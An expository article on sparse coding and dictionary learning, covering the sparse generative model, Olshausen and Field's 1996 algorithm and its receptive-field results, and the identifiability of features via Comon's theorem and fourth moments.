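# Sparse coding and whether trained neural networks recover sparse features

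## The sparse coding model and what it means to recover a feature

Sparse coding models each data point as the sum of a few elements from a large set. All the data points share this set, but each uses its own selection from it. One second of piano music might contain three notes out of eighty-eight, and a small patch of a photograph might contain two edges out of the thousands that could appear there. The hard part is inferring both the elements and the selections from the data alone.

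Sparse coding comes from neuroscience. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays in sensory pathways recode their input to reduce redundancy while losing little information, and speculated that at the highest level only a few neurons are active at any instant. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, judged that this "efficient coding" hypothesis had overemphasized compression but was right about the importance of redundancy. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed a learning algorithm based on sparseness and ran it on photographs.

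Training a neural network on such data adjusts its weights to reduce an error, without explicitly requiring them to match the elements that generated the data. Only a proof or an experiment can show whether the weights end up aligned with those elements.

### The model

Every data point x is a list of d numbers, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. The sparse coding model is

x = As + noise.

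Here A is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is a *feature*, a hidden direction in the data space, and by convention it has length 1. The whole matrix is the *dictionary*; much of the literature says "atom" or "dictionary element" for a feature. The vector s holds m *coefficients*, one for each feature, and multiplying by A adds up the features in those amounts:

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ + noise.

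Feature i is *active* in a data point when its coefficient sᵢ is not zero. The *activity rate* θ is the probability that a feature is active, and the features are sparse when θ is small. With 1,000 features and θ = 0.01, about ten are active in a typical data point. An observer sees n samples of x but not A or s.

A proof must assume a specific rule for how the coefficients are generated. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, use the *Bernoulli–Gaussian* rule, in which a coefficient is zero with probability 1 − θ and is otherwise drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/θ. This keeps the coefficient's variance at 1 for any θ, so a rarer feature is larger when it appears (at θ = 0.01 its typical size is 10). *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) considers both this rule and one in which a fixed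 number of features is active in every data point.

A dictionary with as many features as dimensions (m = d) is *complete*, and one with more is *overcomplete*. The features of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular, or even linearly independent. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, single out the overcomplete case as being of particular interest for the brain.

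In sparse coding, most of the coefficients are zero, and the directions can have any entries. Sparse PCA, which *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) uses as a standard example, has a similar name but assumes that the hidden direction itself has few nonzero entries.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take d = 2 and m = 3, with features at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, √3/2).

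Exactly one of the three features is active in each data point. Each feature is equally likely to be active (so θ = 1/3), the active coefficient comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no noise. If the second feature is active with coefficient 2, the data point is (1, √3). Every other point that uses the second feature lies on the same line through the origin, and the sign of its coefficient determines which side it is on. A thousand samples therefore form three lines that cross at the origin, with fewer points farther out. A little noise would blur the lines into streaks.

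Now suppose that all three features are active in every point, with independent Gaussian coefficients. The sum of these Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the cloud is a round blob without arms. The dictionary is the same as before, but it can't be identified from the cloud.

The star also shows that an overcomplete dictionary can describe the same point in many ways. Because a₁ + a₃ = a₂, the point (1, √3) equals 2a₂, but it also equals 2a₁ + 2a₃ and infinitely many other mixtures. Only the first description uses a single feature. Whether the sparsest description is unique depends on the *spark* of the dictionary, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that it is unique if the spark is more than twice the number of active features. The star's dictionary has spark 3, so the sparsest description is unique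 when one feature is active. It is not unique when two are active, because any pair of the three features can produce any point in the plane.

### Two models of the data

In the *full dictionary* model, every feature is sparse, as in the star, and the learner must find m directions. In the easiest version, the dictionary is complete and its features are perpendicular, so the coefficient of feature i is the inner product of aᵢ with x, apart from noise. A learner that has found the directions can then compute the coefficients directly.

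The *single-feature* model hides one direction v and makes everything else uninformative. Along v the data follow some non-Gaussian distribution, and along every perpendicular direction they follow a standard Gaussian:

x = sv + g,

where s is the coefficient and g is Gaussian noise with no component along v. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, give this definition; the name in their title is the usual one for the problem. With a Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient in three dimensions, the cloud looks like a flat disc (the points where s = 0) with a thin haze above and below it. The model is in fact an extreme case of the full dictionary, one with perpendicular features of which a single one is sparse and all the others have θ = 1. Its attraction for theorists is that there is only one thing to find, and a single number measures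 progress toward it.

Some results concern non-Gaussian coefficients, a wider category than sparse ones. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, work mainly with a coefficient that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise. This coefficient is never zero, so it is not sparse. Their simulations with a Laplace distribution, which is much closer to sparse because it has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, gave the same qualitative results.

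### Variance, kurtosis, overlap and gradient descent

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of the d coordinates. PCA works well when the interesting part of the data lies in a few high-variance directions. It is useless on the star because the variance is ½ in every direction, so no single direction has the greatest variance. The problem extends beyond this example because correlations leave a rotation of the dictionary undetermined.

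*Whitening* multiplies each data point by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this simplifies the problem by making the features perpendicular when the dictionary is complete and the coefficients are independent with equal variance. Whitening also removes the differences in variance that PCA relies on. In the model of Ricci and colleagues, the raw data have variance 1 + β along v, where β is the strength of the signal, and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction, so PCA would find v. Whitening shrinks the data along v by a factor of √(1 + β), after which only the shape of the distribution distinguishes v from other directions.

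*Excess kurtosis*, the simplest measure of that shape, is the average fourth power of a variable rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient it is 3/θ − 3, which is 27 at θ = 0.1 and 297 at θ = 0.01, because fourth powers give enormous weight to rare large values. The ±1 coefficient has no large values, and its excess kurtosis is −2. In whitened data, a direction with large excess kurtosis is therefore a good candidate for a sparse feature. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the family of methods that search for non-Gaussian directions with measures like this one. Kurtosis can miss visible structure, however. On the star, it is 1.5 along every direction, so it doesn't distinguish the arms from the gaps.

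*Overlap* measures how close a learned direction is to the true one. If w is the learned unit vector and v is the feature, the overlap is the absolute value of their inner product. It is 1 when the two lie on the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 10,000. Training from random weights starts at about this level, and the *search phase* is the stretch of training before the overlap rises above it.

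*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network. A loss function measures the network's error. At each step, the training program uses one sample or a small batch to estimate the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. If the weights must form a unit vector, the program rescales them after the step. SGD uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it can stay in the search phase for a long time if the loss is nearly flat around zero overlap.

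### What counts as recovery

Flipping the sign of a feature and of all its coefficients leaves the data unchanged, so no method can tell v from −v. Recovering a single feature therefore means finding the line it lies on, with an overlap close to 1. Proofs often first show a weaker result, that the overlap stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. This is still far better than chance, since the overlap of a random direction shrinks toward zero.

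The order of a dictionary's columns is also ambiguous, because one can rearrange them and rearrange the coefficients to match. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) notes that fixing the length of the columns removes a third ambiguity, scale, and leaves only order and sign. Recovering a dictionary therefore means learning columns that pair one to one with the true features, with an overlap close to 1 in every pair. A method can also recover some features and miss others.

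Good reconstruction does not imply that the features have been recovered. Any two directions that are not parallel can reconstruct every point of the star exactly. Two directions midway between the arms do so too, but the description they give is not sparse. A correct dictionary also does not guarantee correct coefficients. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that computing sparse coefficients with a single learned function is hard even when the dictionary is fixed and known.

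### Three questions about recovery

Three separate questions about recovering a feature are easily confused: whether the data determine the feature, whether an efficient algorithm can find it, and whether a network trained by gradient descent does find it.

Whether the data determine the feature depends on the information they contain, assuming unlimited computing time. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that they can, for dictionaries in which no two different sparse combinations produce the same point. If k of the m features are active at a time, then m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m samples can determine the dictionary, up to order and scale and with an error proportional to the noise, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. This is three samples for the star, one on each line. For 100 features with five active at a time,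 it is about 30 billion, though far fewer may be enough. In the single-feature model, a number of samples proportional to d is enough, under modest assumptions about the non-Gaussian distribution.

Using so few samples, however, may require trying every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the obvious test, which is to cover the sphere with a fine grid of candidate directions, project the data onto each one, and check whether the result looks Gaussian. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which makes the test infeasible even at d = 100. An efficient algorithm's running time grows only as a power of d, and for the whitened model of Ricci and colleagues such algorithms need on the order of d² samples. The difference between d and d² is an *information-computation gap*. The evidence for such gaps consists of proofs about particular families of algorithms. Diakonikolas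 and colleagues added a proof for a larger family, but no proof covers every efficient algorithm.

A network trained by gradient descent may fail to recover a feature that another efficient algorithm can recover. FastICA, the most popular algorithm for ICA, has a similar limitation. When Ricci and colleagues gave it d² samples at each step, its overlap with the feature did not get past about 1/√d. It recovered the feature reliably only with d⁴ samples at each step. For d = 100, d² is ten thousand samples and d⁴ is a hundred million.

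For neural networks, there is suggestive evidence from real data. The same paper tracked three image-recognition networks as they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured the excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses. It started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, as edge-like filters appeared in the weights. So these networks did move toward strongly non-Gaussian directions. But nobody knows the true features of photographs, if there are any, so nobody can compute how much the learned weights overlap with them. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to reconstruct their input from a few active hidden units, raise the same difficulty. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls it "poorly understood" whether the dictionaries they learn meet the conditions for unique sparse coefficients. A direct test of recovery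 needs synthetic data, in which the experimenter has planted the features and can check the learned weights against them.

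## Olshausen and Field's algorithm and its results on natural images

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) described an algorithm that learns a dictionary from data. Olshausen and Field tested it on artificial images built from features they had chosen, and then ran it on photographs. The paper is best known for the results on photographs, because the learned features looked like the patterns of light and dark that excite neurons in the visual cortex. The artificial images provide stronger evidence about recovery, because the learned features could be compared with the ones used to build the images.

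### The cost function and the two loops

The algorithm adjusts the dictionary A and the coefficients s to make one number small, on average over the images x:

E = ‖x − As‖² + λ[S(s₁) + S(s₂) + … + S(sₘ)].

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a sparseness penalty, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the error. Olshausen and Field tried |s|, log(1 + s²) and −exp(−s²) for S, and all three gave qualitatively similar results.

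A useful penalty is smaller for one large coefficient than for several moderate ones with the same sum of squares. The table compares the two cases for a pair of coefficients, with the plain square for contrast.

| Penalty S(s) | One active: (√2, 0) | Both active: (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| \|s\| | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| log(1 + s²) | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| −exp(−s²) | −1.14 | −0.74 |
| s² | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The plain square gives both pairs the same penalty, while the other three functions give the sparse pair a lower one. In the star example, the penalty |s| is also lower for the sparser description, with a total of 2λ for 2a₂ and 4λ for the equivalent 2a₁ + 2a₃.

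Learning runs in two nested loops. The inner loop holds the dictionary fixed and settles the coefficients for one image by gradient descent on E. Each coefficient changes at the rate

aᵢ·x − Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)sⱼ − (λ/2)S′(sᵢ),

where the dot is an inner product and S′ is the slope of the penalty. The first term raises the coefficient of a feature that matches the image. The second holds it back once the reconstruction already covers that part of the image, whether through this feature or through others pointing in a similar direction. The third pulls it toward zero. With the log penalty the slope is 1 at s = 1 but only about 0.2 at s = 10, so the pull wears down moderate coefficients and leaves large ones nearly alone.

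The outer loop updates the features. After a batch of images, feature aᵢ takes a small step in the direction of the average of sᵢ(x − As). The residual, x − As, is the part of the image that the reconstruction missed, so each feature moves toward whatever was missing from the images that used it. The penalty does not appear in this rule, but it affects the features indirectly by shrinking the coefficients, which leaves a residual for the features to learn from. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) describes the result as a set of features that tolerate this shrinking with the least reconstruction error.

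The algorithm must control the length of each feature separately from minimizing E, because doubling a feature and halving its coefficient leaves As unchanged but lowers the penalty. Gradient descent on E alone would lengthen the features without limit while the coefficients shrank toward zero, and the penalty would soon have little effect. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths during training so that every coefficient kept the same variance, a kind of normalization that Olshausen later called "rather ad hoc".

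E is not convex in the dictionary and the coefficients together, so gradient descent can settle on a dictionary that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. The 1996 paper contains experiments but no proof of recovery.

The algorithm is also a kind of neural network. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes a network in which each unit's output is a coefficient, aᵢ·x is its feedforward input, and the other two terms represent connections between units and self-inhibition. Unlike most current networks, it has an explicit sparseness penalty in its loss and solves a new optimization problem for every image. (Sparse autoencoders replace this step with a single pass through a layer.) The algorithm's success therefore doesn't settle whether networks without the penalty and the per-image optimization find sparse features.

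### Tests on artificial images

Olshausen and Field made three sets of artificial images. In the first, the features were single pixels, each with a value drawn independently from a Laplace (two-sided exponential) distribution, so most pixels were near zero and a few were far from it. In the second, the features were gratings, striped patterns that fill the whole image, combined in the same way. In the third, the features were Gabor functions, short striped patches that fade out at the edges, and they were not orthogonal to one another.

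Training started from random features and used the penalty −exp(−s²). In all three cases, the learned features matched those Olshausen and Field had used to build the images. Principal component analysis could not have done this even for the single pixels, because they all have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The Gabor functions are the hardest of the three tests because they are not perpendicular. The inner product of one Gabor function with the image therefore mixes its own coefficient with those of its neighbors, and the inner loop has to separate them.

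The sparseness in the first two sets was mild. A Laplace variable is almost never exactly zero, and its excess kurtosis is 3, compared with 27 for a Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient with θ = 0.1. So the algorithm did not require features to be completely absent from most images.

These early demonstrations of recovery were brief. The evidence is pictures of sample training images beside the learned features. The paper does not report overlaps, the number of training images or a failure rate. The tests show that gradient descent on E can recover a planted dictionary, including one with non-perpendicular features, but not how reliably it does so or how much data it needs.

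### The run on photographs

The ten photographs showed scenes from the American northwest, and each was 512 × 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field filtered them first. Natural images vary much more at low spatial frequencies (broad, gradual changes in brightness) than at high ones, so squared error would have given the low frequencies most of the weight. The filter evened out the variance across frequencies, a form of whitening. It also weakened the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid produces artifacts.

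Olshausen and Field then cut out patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so d = 256, and trained 192 features. There were fewer features than pixels, but the filtered patches varied little in some of the 256 dimensions. The penalty was log(1 + s²), with λ set to 0.14 times the standard deviation of the images, and they updated the features after every 100 patches. The features became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations. The ten scenes contain only 10,240 non-overlapping patches, so the presentations were far from 400,000 independent samples.

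Nearly all of the learned features were small striped patterns that were localized (confined to one part of the image patch), oriented (with stripes running in one direction) and bandpass (limited to a narrow range of spatial frequencies). The exceptions were the low-frequency features, which spread over a larger area. Olshausen and Field's other 1996 paper reports the same kind of result for 144 features on 12 × 12 pixel patches.

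Olshausen and Field checked that the code had become sparser by comparing it with the code from the random starting features at the same λ. The entropy of the coefficients, roughly the number of bits needed to record each one, fell from 4.6 to 4.0, and their kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. After training, the squared reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

The coefficients for the random features already had a kurtosis of 7.0 because the inner loop pushes coefficients toward zero whatever the dictionary. Heavy-tailed coefficients are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is good. The rise from 7.0 to 20 is better evidence, since λ and the images were the same and only the features had changed.

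Principal components of the same kind of image look quite different. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 components of 8 × 8 patches and found that they stretch across the whole patch and that the vast majority resemble no known receptive field. They also tried structured noise without edges, which had the same amount of each spatial frequency as photographs but random phases, and the components looked identical. Principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, which determine how much of each frequency an image contains but not how the frequencies line up to form an edge.

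*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* illustrates the same point with a picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field synthesized a new image that matched the picture's statistics for all pairs of pixels within an 8-pixel radius, but the oriented lines did not appear in it. When they matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead, the local line structure reappeared.

### The penalty as a prior

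George Harpur pointed out that the cost function has a probabilistic interpretation, and Olshausen worked it out in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every pixel, and that the coefficients are independent with a density proportional to exp(−cS(s)), where c is a constant. This density is the *prior*, the distribution that the model assumes for a coefficient before seeing the image. The probability of an image x together with coefficients s is then proportional to

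exp(−‖x − As‖²/2σ²) × exp(−c[S(s₁) + … + S(sₘ)]).

Its negative logarithm is E/2σ² plus a constant, with λ = 2σ²c. Minimizing E over the coefficients therefore finds the most probable ones, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, up to scale. The penalty |s| corresponds to a Laplace prior, and log(1 + s²) to a Cauchy prior, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + s²) when c = 1. Olshausen and Field knew of no precedent for −exp(−s²).

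All three priors peak at zero, but unlike the Bernoulli–Gaussian rule, none gives a positive probability to a coefficient of exactly zero. Olshausen and Millman (1999), in *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, used a prior closer to that rule. It combines a narrow Gaussian around zero for inactive coefficients with one or more wide Gaussians for active ones. Their method learns the prior's parameters along with the features.

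In the probabilistic view, a natural score for a dictionary is the probability it assigns to the images. Computing that probability requires averaging over every possible coefficient vector, which is an intractable integral in m dimensions. The 1996 algorithm instead uses the value at the single best coefficient vector. Olshausen justifies this by arguing that when there is little noise, most of the integral comes from coefficient vectors near the best one.

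The problem already appears in one dimension. Let x = a·s plus a little noise, where a is the length of the feature and s has density p. The true density of x is then about p(x/a)/a, while the value at the peak is proportional to p(x/a) alone. As a grows, x/a approaches zero, where p is largest, so lengthening the feature always raises the peak value. Including the missing factor 1/a, which comes from the narrowing of the peak, would have stopped the growth. This is why Olshausen and Field had to control the lengths by hand.

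Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, restored the missing factor approximately by fitting a Gaussian around the peak. Their learning rule adds a second term to the 1996 rule and needs no rescaling step. If the dictionary is complete and there is no noise, the integral has an exact solution. Olshausen showed that maximizing it gives the independent component analysis algorithm that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1995.

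*Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* lists another drawback of the best-value approximation, which is that it tends to break down when the noise is low. But Olshausen had defended the approximation for that very case. The breakdown may be partly because λ = 2σ²c, so as the noise goes to zero, λ does too, and the penalty loses its influence on the features.

With an overcomplete dictionary, many sets of coefficients can describe an image equally accurately, and the prior determines which one is used. This makes the coefficients a nonlinear function of the image, even though the image is a linear function of the coefficients. On the star, if λ is small enough to ignore the shrinkage, the coefficient of a₁ is 2 for the point 2a₁ and 0 for the point 2a₃. The sum of those two points is 2a₂. A linear code would give a₁ a coefficient of 2 for this sum, but the sparse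 code gives it 0 because a₂ alone accounts for the point with a smaller penalty. Olshausen and Field suggested in their 1997 paper that this kind of nonlinearity could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in the visual cortex.

### The comparison with simple cells

*Simple cells* are neurons in V1, the first cortical area that processes visual input. The *receptive field* of a simple cell is the arrangement of light and dark that drives it. Like the learned features, it is usually localized, oriented and bandpass. A unit's receptive field can differ from its feature because the other units also affect its response. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped each unit's response to single spots, as a physiologist would, and found receptive fields very similar to the features.

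The learned features had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Simple cells have a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. Olshausen and Field judged the match reasonable. They concluded that the objectives of preserving information and keeping the code sparse are sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells.

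A more detailed comparison found a poorer match. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, measured receptive fields in macaque monkeys, kept 70 after discarding those with signs of eye movement, and compared their shapes with the predictions of sparse coding and independent component analysis. Both methods produced receptive fields with more alternating light and dark bands than the real ones, and very few of the round, blob-like receptive fields that are common in monkeys. Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories because their predictions depend on the choice of images, the filtering and the details of the algorithm, and nobody had explored those thoroughly.

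In *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, Rehn and Sommer (2007) traced the mismatch to the penalty. The original penalties limit the overall level of activity but let many units stay slightly active. Rehn and Sommer used a fixed penalty for each nonzero coefficient. This makes finding the best set of active features an NP-complete problem, so their network solves it approximately. They trained their network and the 1996 algorithm on 16 × 16 patches, giving each model three times as many features as input dimensions. The 1996 algorithm produced only edge detectors, while the new network also produced blobs and fields with many bands, and its spread of shapes was close to that in Ringach's recordings.

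This result is weaker than it looks because Rehn and Sommer chose the λ for each model that best matched the recordings. That is a fair way to compare the models, but it means the better model's agreement with the monkey data is partly the result of fitting. Also, penalizing the count of active units may not be the decisive change. *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) reports that the penalty |s| can produce the same qualitative variety of shapes when there are four times as many features as pixels, although nobody had compared those shapes with recordings quantitatively.

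Zylberberg and colleagues mainly asked whether a brain could run the algorithm. Olshausen and Field had written that their learning rule has a local network implementation. Zylberberg and colleagues objected that the rule changes the connection between a pixel and a unit according to the residual, which depends on the activities and weights of all the other units. A synapse is unlikely to have access to that information.

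In SAILnet, a network by Zylberberg and colleagues, the units communicate by spikes and every learning rule is local. The feature aᵢ of unit i changes in proportion to sᵢ(x − sᵢaᵢ), where x is the image patch and sᵢ is the unit's spike count. The rule subtracts only the unit's own contribution from the patch, so it is identical to the 1996 rule when no other unit fires. Two further rules keep the network closer to that situation. One strengthens the inhibition between units that fire together too often, and the other adjusts each unit's threshold to hold its average at 0.05 spikes per patch. With 1,536 units, that is about 77 spikes per patch, so the local rule is only an approximation. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that it approaches the 1996 rule, averaged over images, when activity is highly sparse and uncorrelated.

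SAILnet, trained on 16 × 16 patches from Olshausen and Field's photographs, developed blobs, Gabor-like fields and elongated edge detectors, the three kinds of shape found in macaques. Sparse coding can therefore produce realistic receptive fields using learning rules that synapses could plausibly implement. But that doesn't show that V1 does sparse coding. Rehn and Sommer point out that other objectives also lead to fields like those of simple cells, including making the code insensitive to shifts and changes of scale, and making it vary slowly over time. Olshausen and Field also listed direction selectivity and the nonlinear cells of later stages as unexplained.

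### No known dictionary for photographs

Even a perfect match with V1 would not show that the algorithm had recovered the features that generated the photographs, because V1 may not represent those features.

The features the algorithm finds in photographs also depend on the experimenter's choices. Lewicki and Olshausen trained two dictionaries on 12 × 12 patches from the same ten scenes, one with 144 features and one with 288. Nearly all the features in both were Gabor-like, and the larger dictionary covered positions, orientations and scales more densely. Neither size is evidently the right one. In Rehn and Sommer's experiment, a different penalty gave differently shaped features. The general tendency toward small, oriented stripes survives these changes and so probably reflects something about photographs, but the individual features change with the dictionary size and the penalty.

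Lewicki and Olshausen ranked dictionaries by estimating how many bits each one takes to encode the images, which does not require knowing the true features. Their learned dictionaries had lower estimated bit counts than standard Fourier and wavelet dictionaries. But a dictionary can compress or reconstruct images well without recovering the true features.

Photographs may not have true features to recover. The model assumes that an image is a sum of features with independent coefficients, but Olshausen says that such a linear code may be unattainable for natural images. He suggests changing the prior to include dependencies among the coefficients. If the assumption fails for photographs, then x = As only approximates them, and there is no true dictionary.

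## Rotational symmetry and why sparsity identifies the basis

Suppose the data are exactly x = As, where A is the true dictionary and s contains independent coefficients with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are as many features as dimensions. Infinitely many other dictionaries would produce the same variances and correlations, so identifying A requires using some other property of the data.

### Rotations leave the covariance unchanged

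The covariance matrix of the data is the average of xxᵀ, where ᵀ marks a transpose. The coefficients are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the average of ssᵀ is the identity matrix I, and

E[xxᵀ] = A E[ssᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ.

Let Q be any rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, and define a new dictionary A′ = AQᵀ and new coefficients s′ = Qs. The data stay the same, because A′s′ = AQᵀQs = As. The new coefficients are also uncorrelated with variance 1, because E[s′s′ᵀ] = QQᵀ = I. (A′, s′) is therefore as good a description of the data as (A, s) if we consider only variances and correlations.

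Whitening turns x into Us, where U = (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A. Since UUᵀ = I, U is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening therefore reduces the problem from finding an arbitrary invertible matrix to finding a rotation. It can't reduce the problem further, because every rotated copy of the whitened data also has covariance I. In 100 dimensions, a dictionary has 10,000 unknown entries. The covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, which leaves 4,950 unknowns, the angles of the rotation.

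Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, illustrate the problem with four flat shapes. A rectangle and an ellipse are longer in one direction than in the other, so PCA can find their axes from variance. A square and a circle have the same variance in every direction, so PCA returns arbitrary axes for both. A method that uses more than variance can orient the square by its sides, but not the circle, which has no preferred direction.

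Independent Gaussian coefficients have the same rotational symmetry as a circle. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the length of s, so s and Qs have the same distribution for any rotation Q. The dictionaries A and AQ therefore generate data with the same distribution, and no method can tell them apart, even with infinitely many samples. Forré (2026) emphasizes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that this exception is not an artefact of the proofs.

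Sparse coefficients behave like the square. Take two Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with θ = 0.1 and rotate them by 45 degrees:

s₁′ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, s₂′ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The new pair is uncorrelated but far from independent. When only one of the original coefficients is active, s₁′ and s₂′ have exactly the same size. That happens in 18% of the data points, while both originals are active in only 1%. So in 18 out of every 19 points where at least one original is active, the size of one rotated coefficient determines the size of the other.

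### Comon's theorem

Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem generalizes this observation. Let the coefficients s be independent, with at most one Gaussian, and let y = Qs for a rotation or reflection Q. If the components of y are independent, then Q is a signed permutation, which only reorders the coefficients and flips signs. The dictionary is therefore determined up to order and sign. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) gives a version in which the components of y need only be pairwise independent.

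The two-dimensional case has a short proof. Let ψ₁(t) = log E[exp(its₁)], where i is the imaginary unit, and define ψ₂ in the same way for s₂. These functions add when independent variables add, and ψ is quadratic only for a Gaussian. Rotate by an angle φ, and write c = cos φ and r = sin φ:

y₁ = cs₁ + rs₂, y₂ = −rs₁ + cs₂.

For any numbers u and v, uy₁ + vy₂ = (cu − rv)s₁ + (ru + cv)s₂, so the corresponding function for the pair (y₁, y₂) is

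ψ₁(cu − rv) + ψ₂(ru + cv).

If y₁ and y₂ were independent, this would equal a function of u plus a function of v, and differentiating once in u and once in v would give zero:

cr[ψ₂″(ru + cv) − ψ₁″(cu − rv)] = 0.

If φ is not a multiple of 90 degrees, cr is not zero, so the two second derivatives must be equal. We can choose u and v to give cu − rv and ru + cv any two values, so both second derivatives must be the same constant. Then ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, and both coefficients are Gaussian. So if either coefficient is non-Gaussian, φ must be a multiple of 90 degrees.

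In higher dimensions, the proof relies on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published in the 1950s. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose that the components of y are independent but Q is not a signed permutation. Then some coefficient appears in two components, yⱼ and yₖ. Rows j and k of Q are perpendicular, so the products of their entries sum to zero. One of these products is nonzero, so at least one other must be too. At least two coefficients therefore appear in both components, and both must be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption.

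The condition on Gaussians is also necessary, because rotating two Gaussian coefficients in their own plane leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states the theorem as "if and only if". The non-Gaussian features remain identifiable however many Gaussians there are, because a non-Gaussian coefficient can never appear in two components of y. This is why the direction v in the single-feature model is identifiable even though the other d − 1 directions are Gaussian.

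The result can also hold with Gaussian noise. Forré calls a variable *Gaussian-free* if it can't be written as another variable plus independent Gaussian noise. If all the coefficients are Gaussian-free and the features are linearly independent, the coefficients remain identifiable up to order, sign, scale and shift under added Gaussian noise of any covariance. A coefficient that is exactly zero with positive probability is Gaussian-free, because a variable with independent Gaussian noise added has zero probability of taking any exact value.

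Comon's theorem covers the ±1 coefficient as well as the Bernoulli–Gaussian one, so it does not require sparsity. Sparsity matters here because it makes a coefficient strongly non-Gaussian, and the fourth moment measures how strongly.

### The fourth moment singles out the features

After whitening, a candidate direction corresponds to a unit vector q, and the projection of the data onto it is y = q₁s₁ + … + q_d s_d. The direction is a true feature if q has a single nonzero entry. Let every coefficient sᵢ have excess kurtosis κ, so that E[sᵢ⁴] = κ + 3.

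The variance of y is Σ qᵢ² = 1 for every q, which is the rotation problem again. The fourth moment is different. Expanding (Σ qᵢsᵢ)⁴ gives many products, but any product in which some coefficient appears exactly once averages to zero, because the coefficients are independent with mean 0. The fourth powers and the products of two squares remain:

E[y⁴] = (κ + 3) Σ qᵢ⁴ + 3 Σ_{i≠j} qᵢ²qⱼ².

Squaring Σ qᵢ² = 1 shows that the second sum equals 1 − Σ qᵢ⁴. Substituting this gives E[y⁴] = 3 + κ Σ qᵢ⁴, so

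excess kurtosis of y = κ Σ qᵢ⁴.

The sum Σ qᵢ⁴ is at most the largest qᵢ², which is at most 1. The sum reaches 1 only when q has a single nonzero entry, so for positive κ the kurtosis is largest exactly at the true features. The table gives values for Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with θ = 0.1 (so κ = 27) in 100 dimensions.

| Direction | Σ qᵢ⁴ | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| A true feature | 1 | 27 |
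| Overlap 0.9 with one feature, the rest on another | 0.69 | 18.7 |
| Equal mix of two features | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Equal mix of ten features | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Random direction, on average | 0.029 | 0.8 |
| Equal mix of all 100 features | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The average for a random direction comes from E[Σ qᵢ⁴] = 3/(d + 2), which is 3/102 here. A random direction mixes nearly all the coordinates, which makes the projection more Gaussian, as the central limit theorem would suggest.

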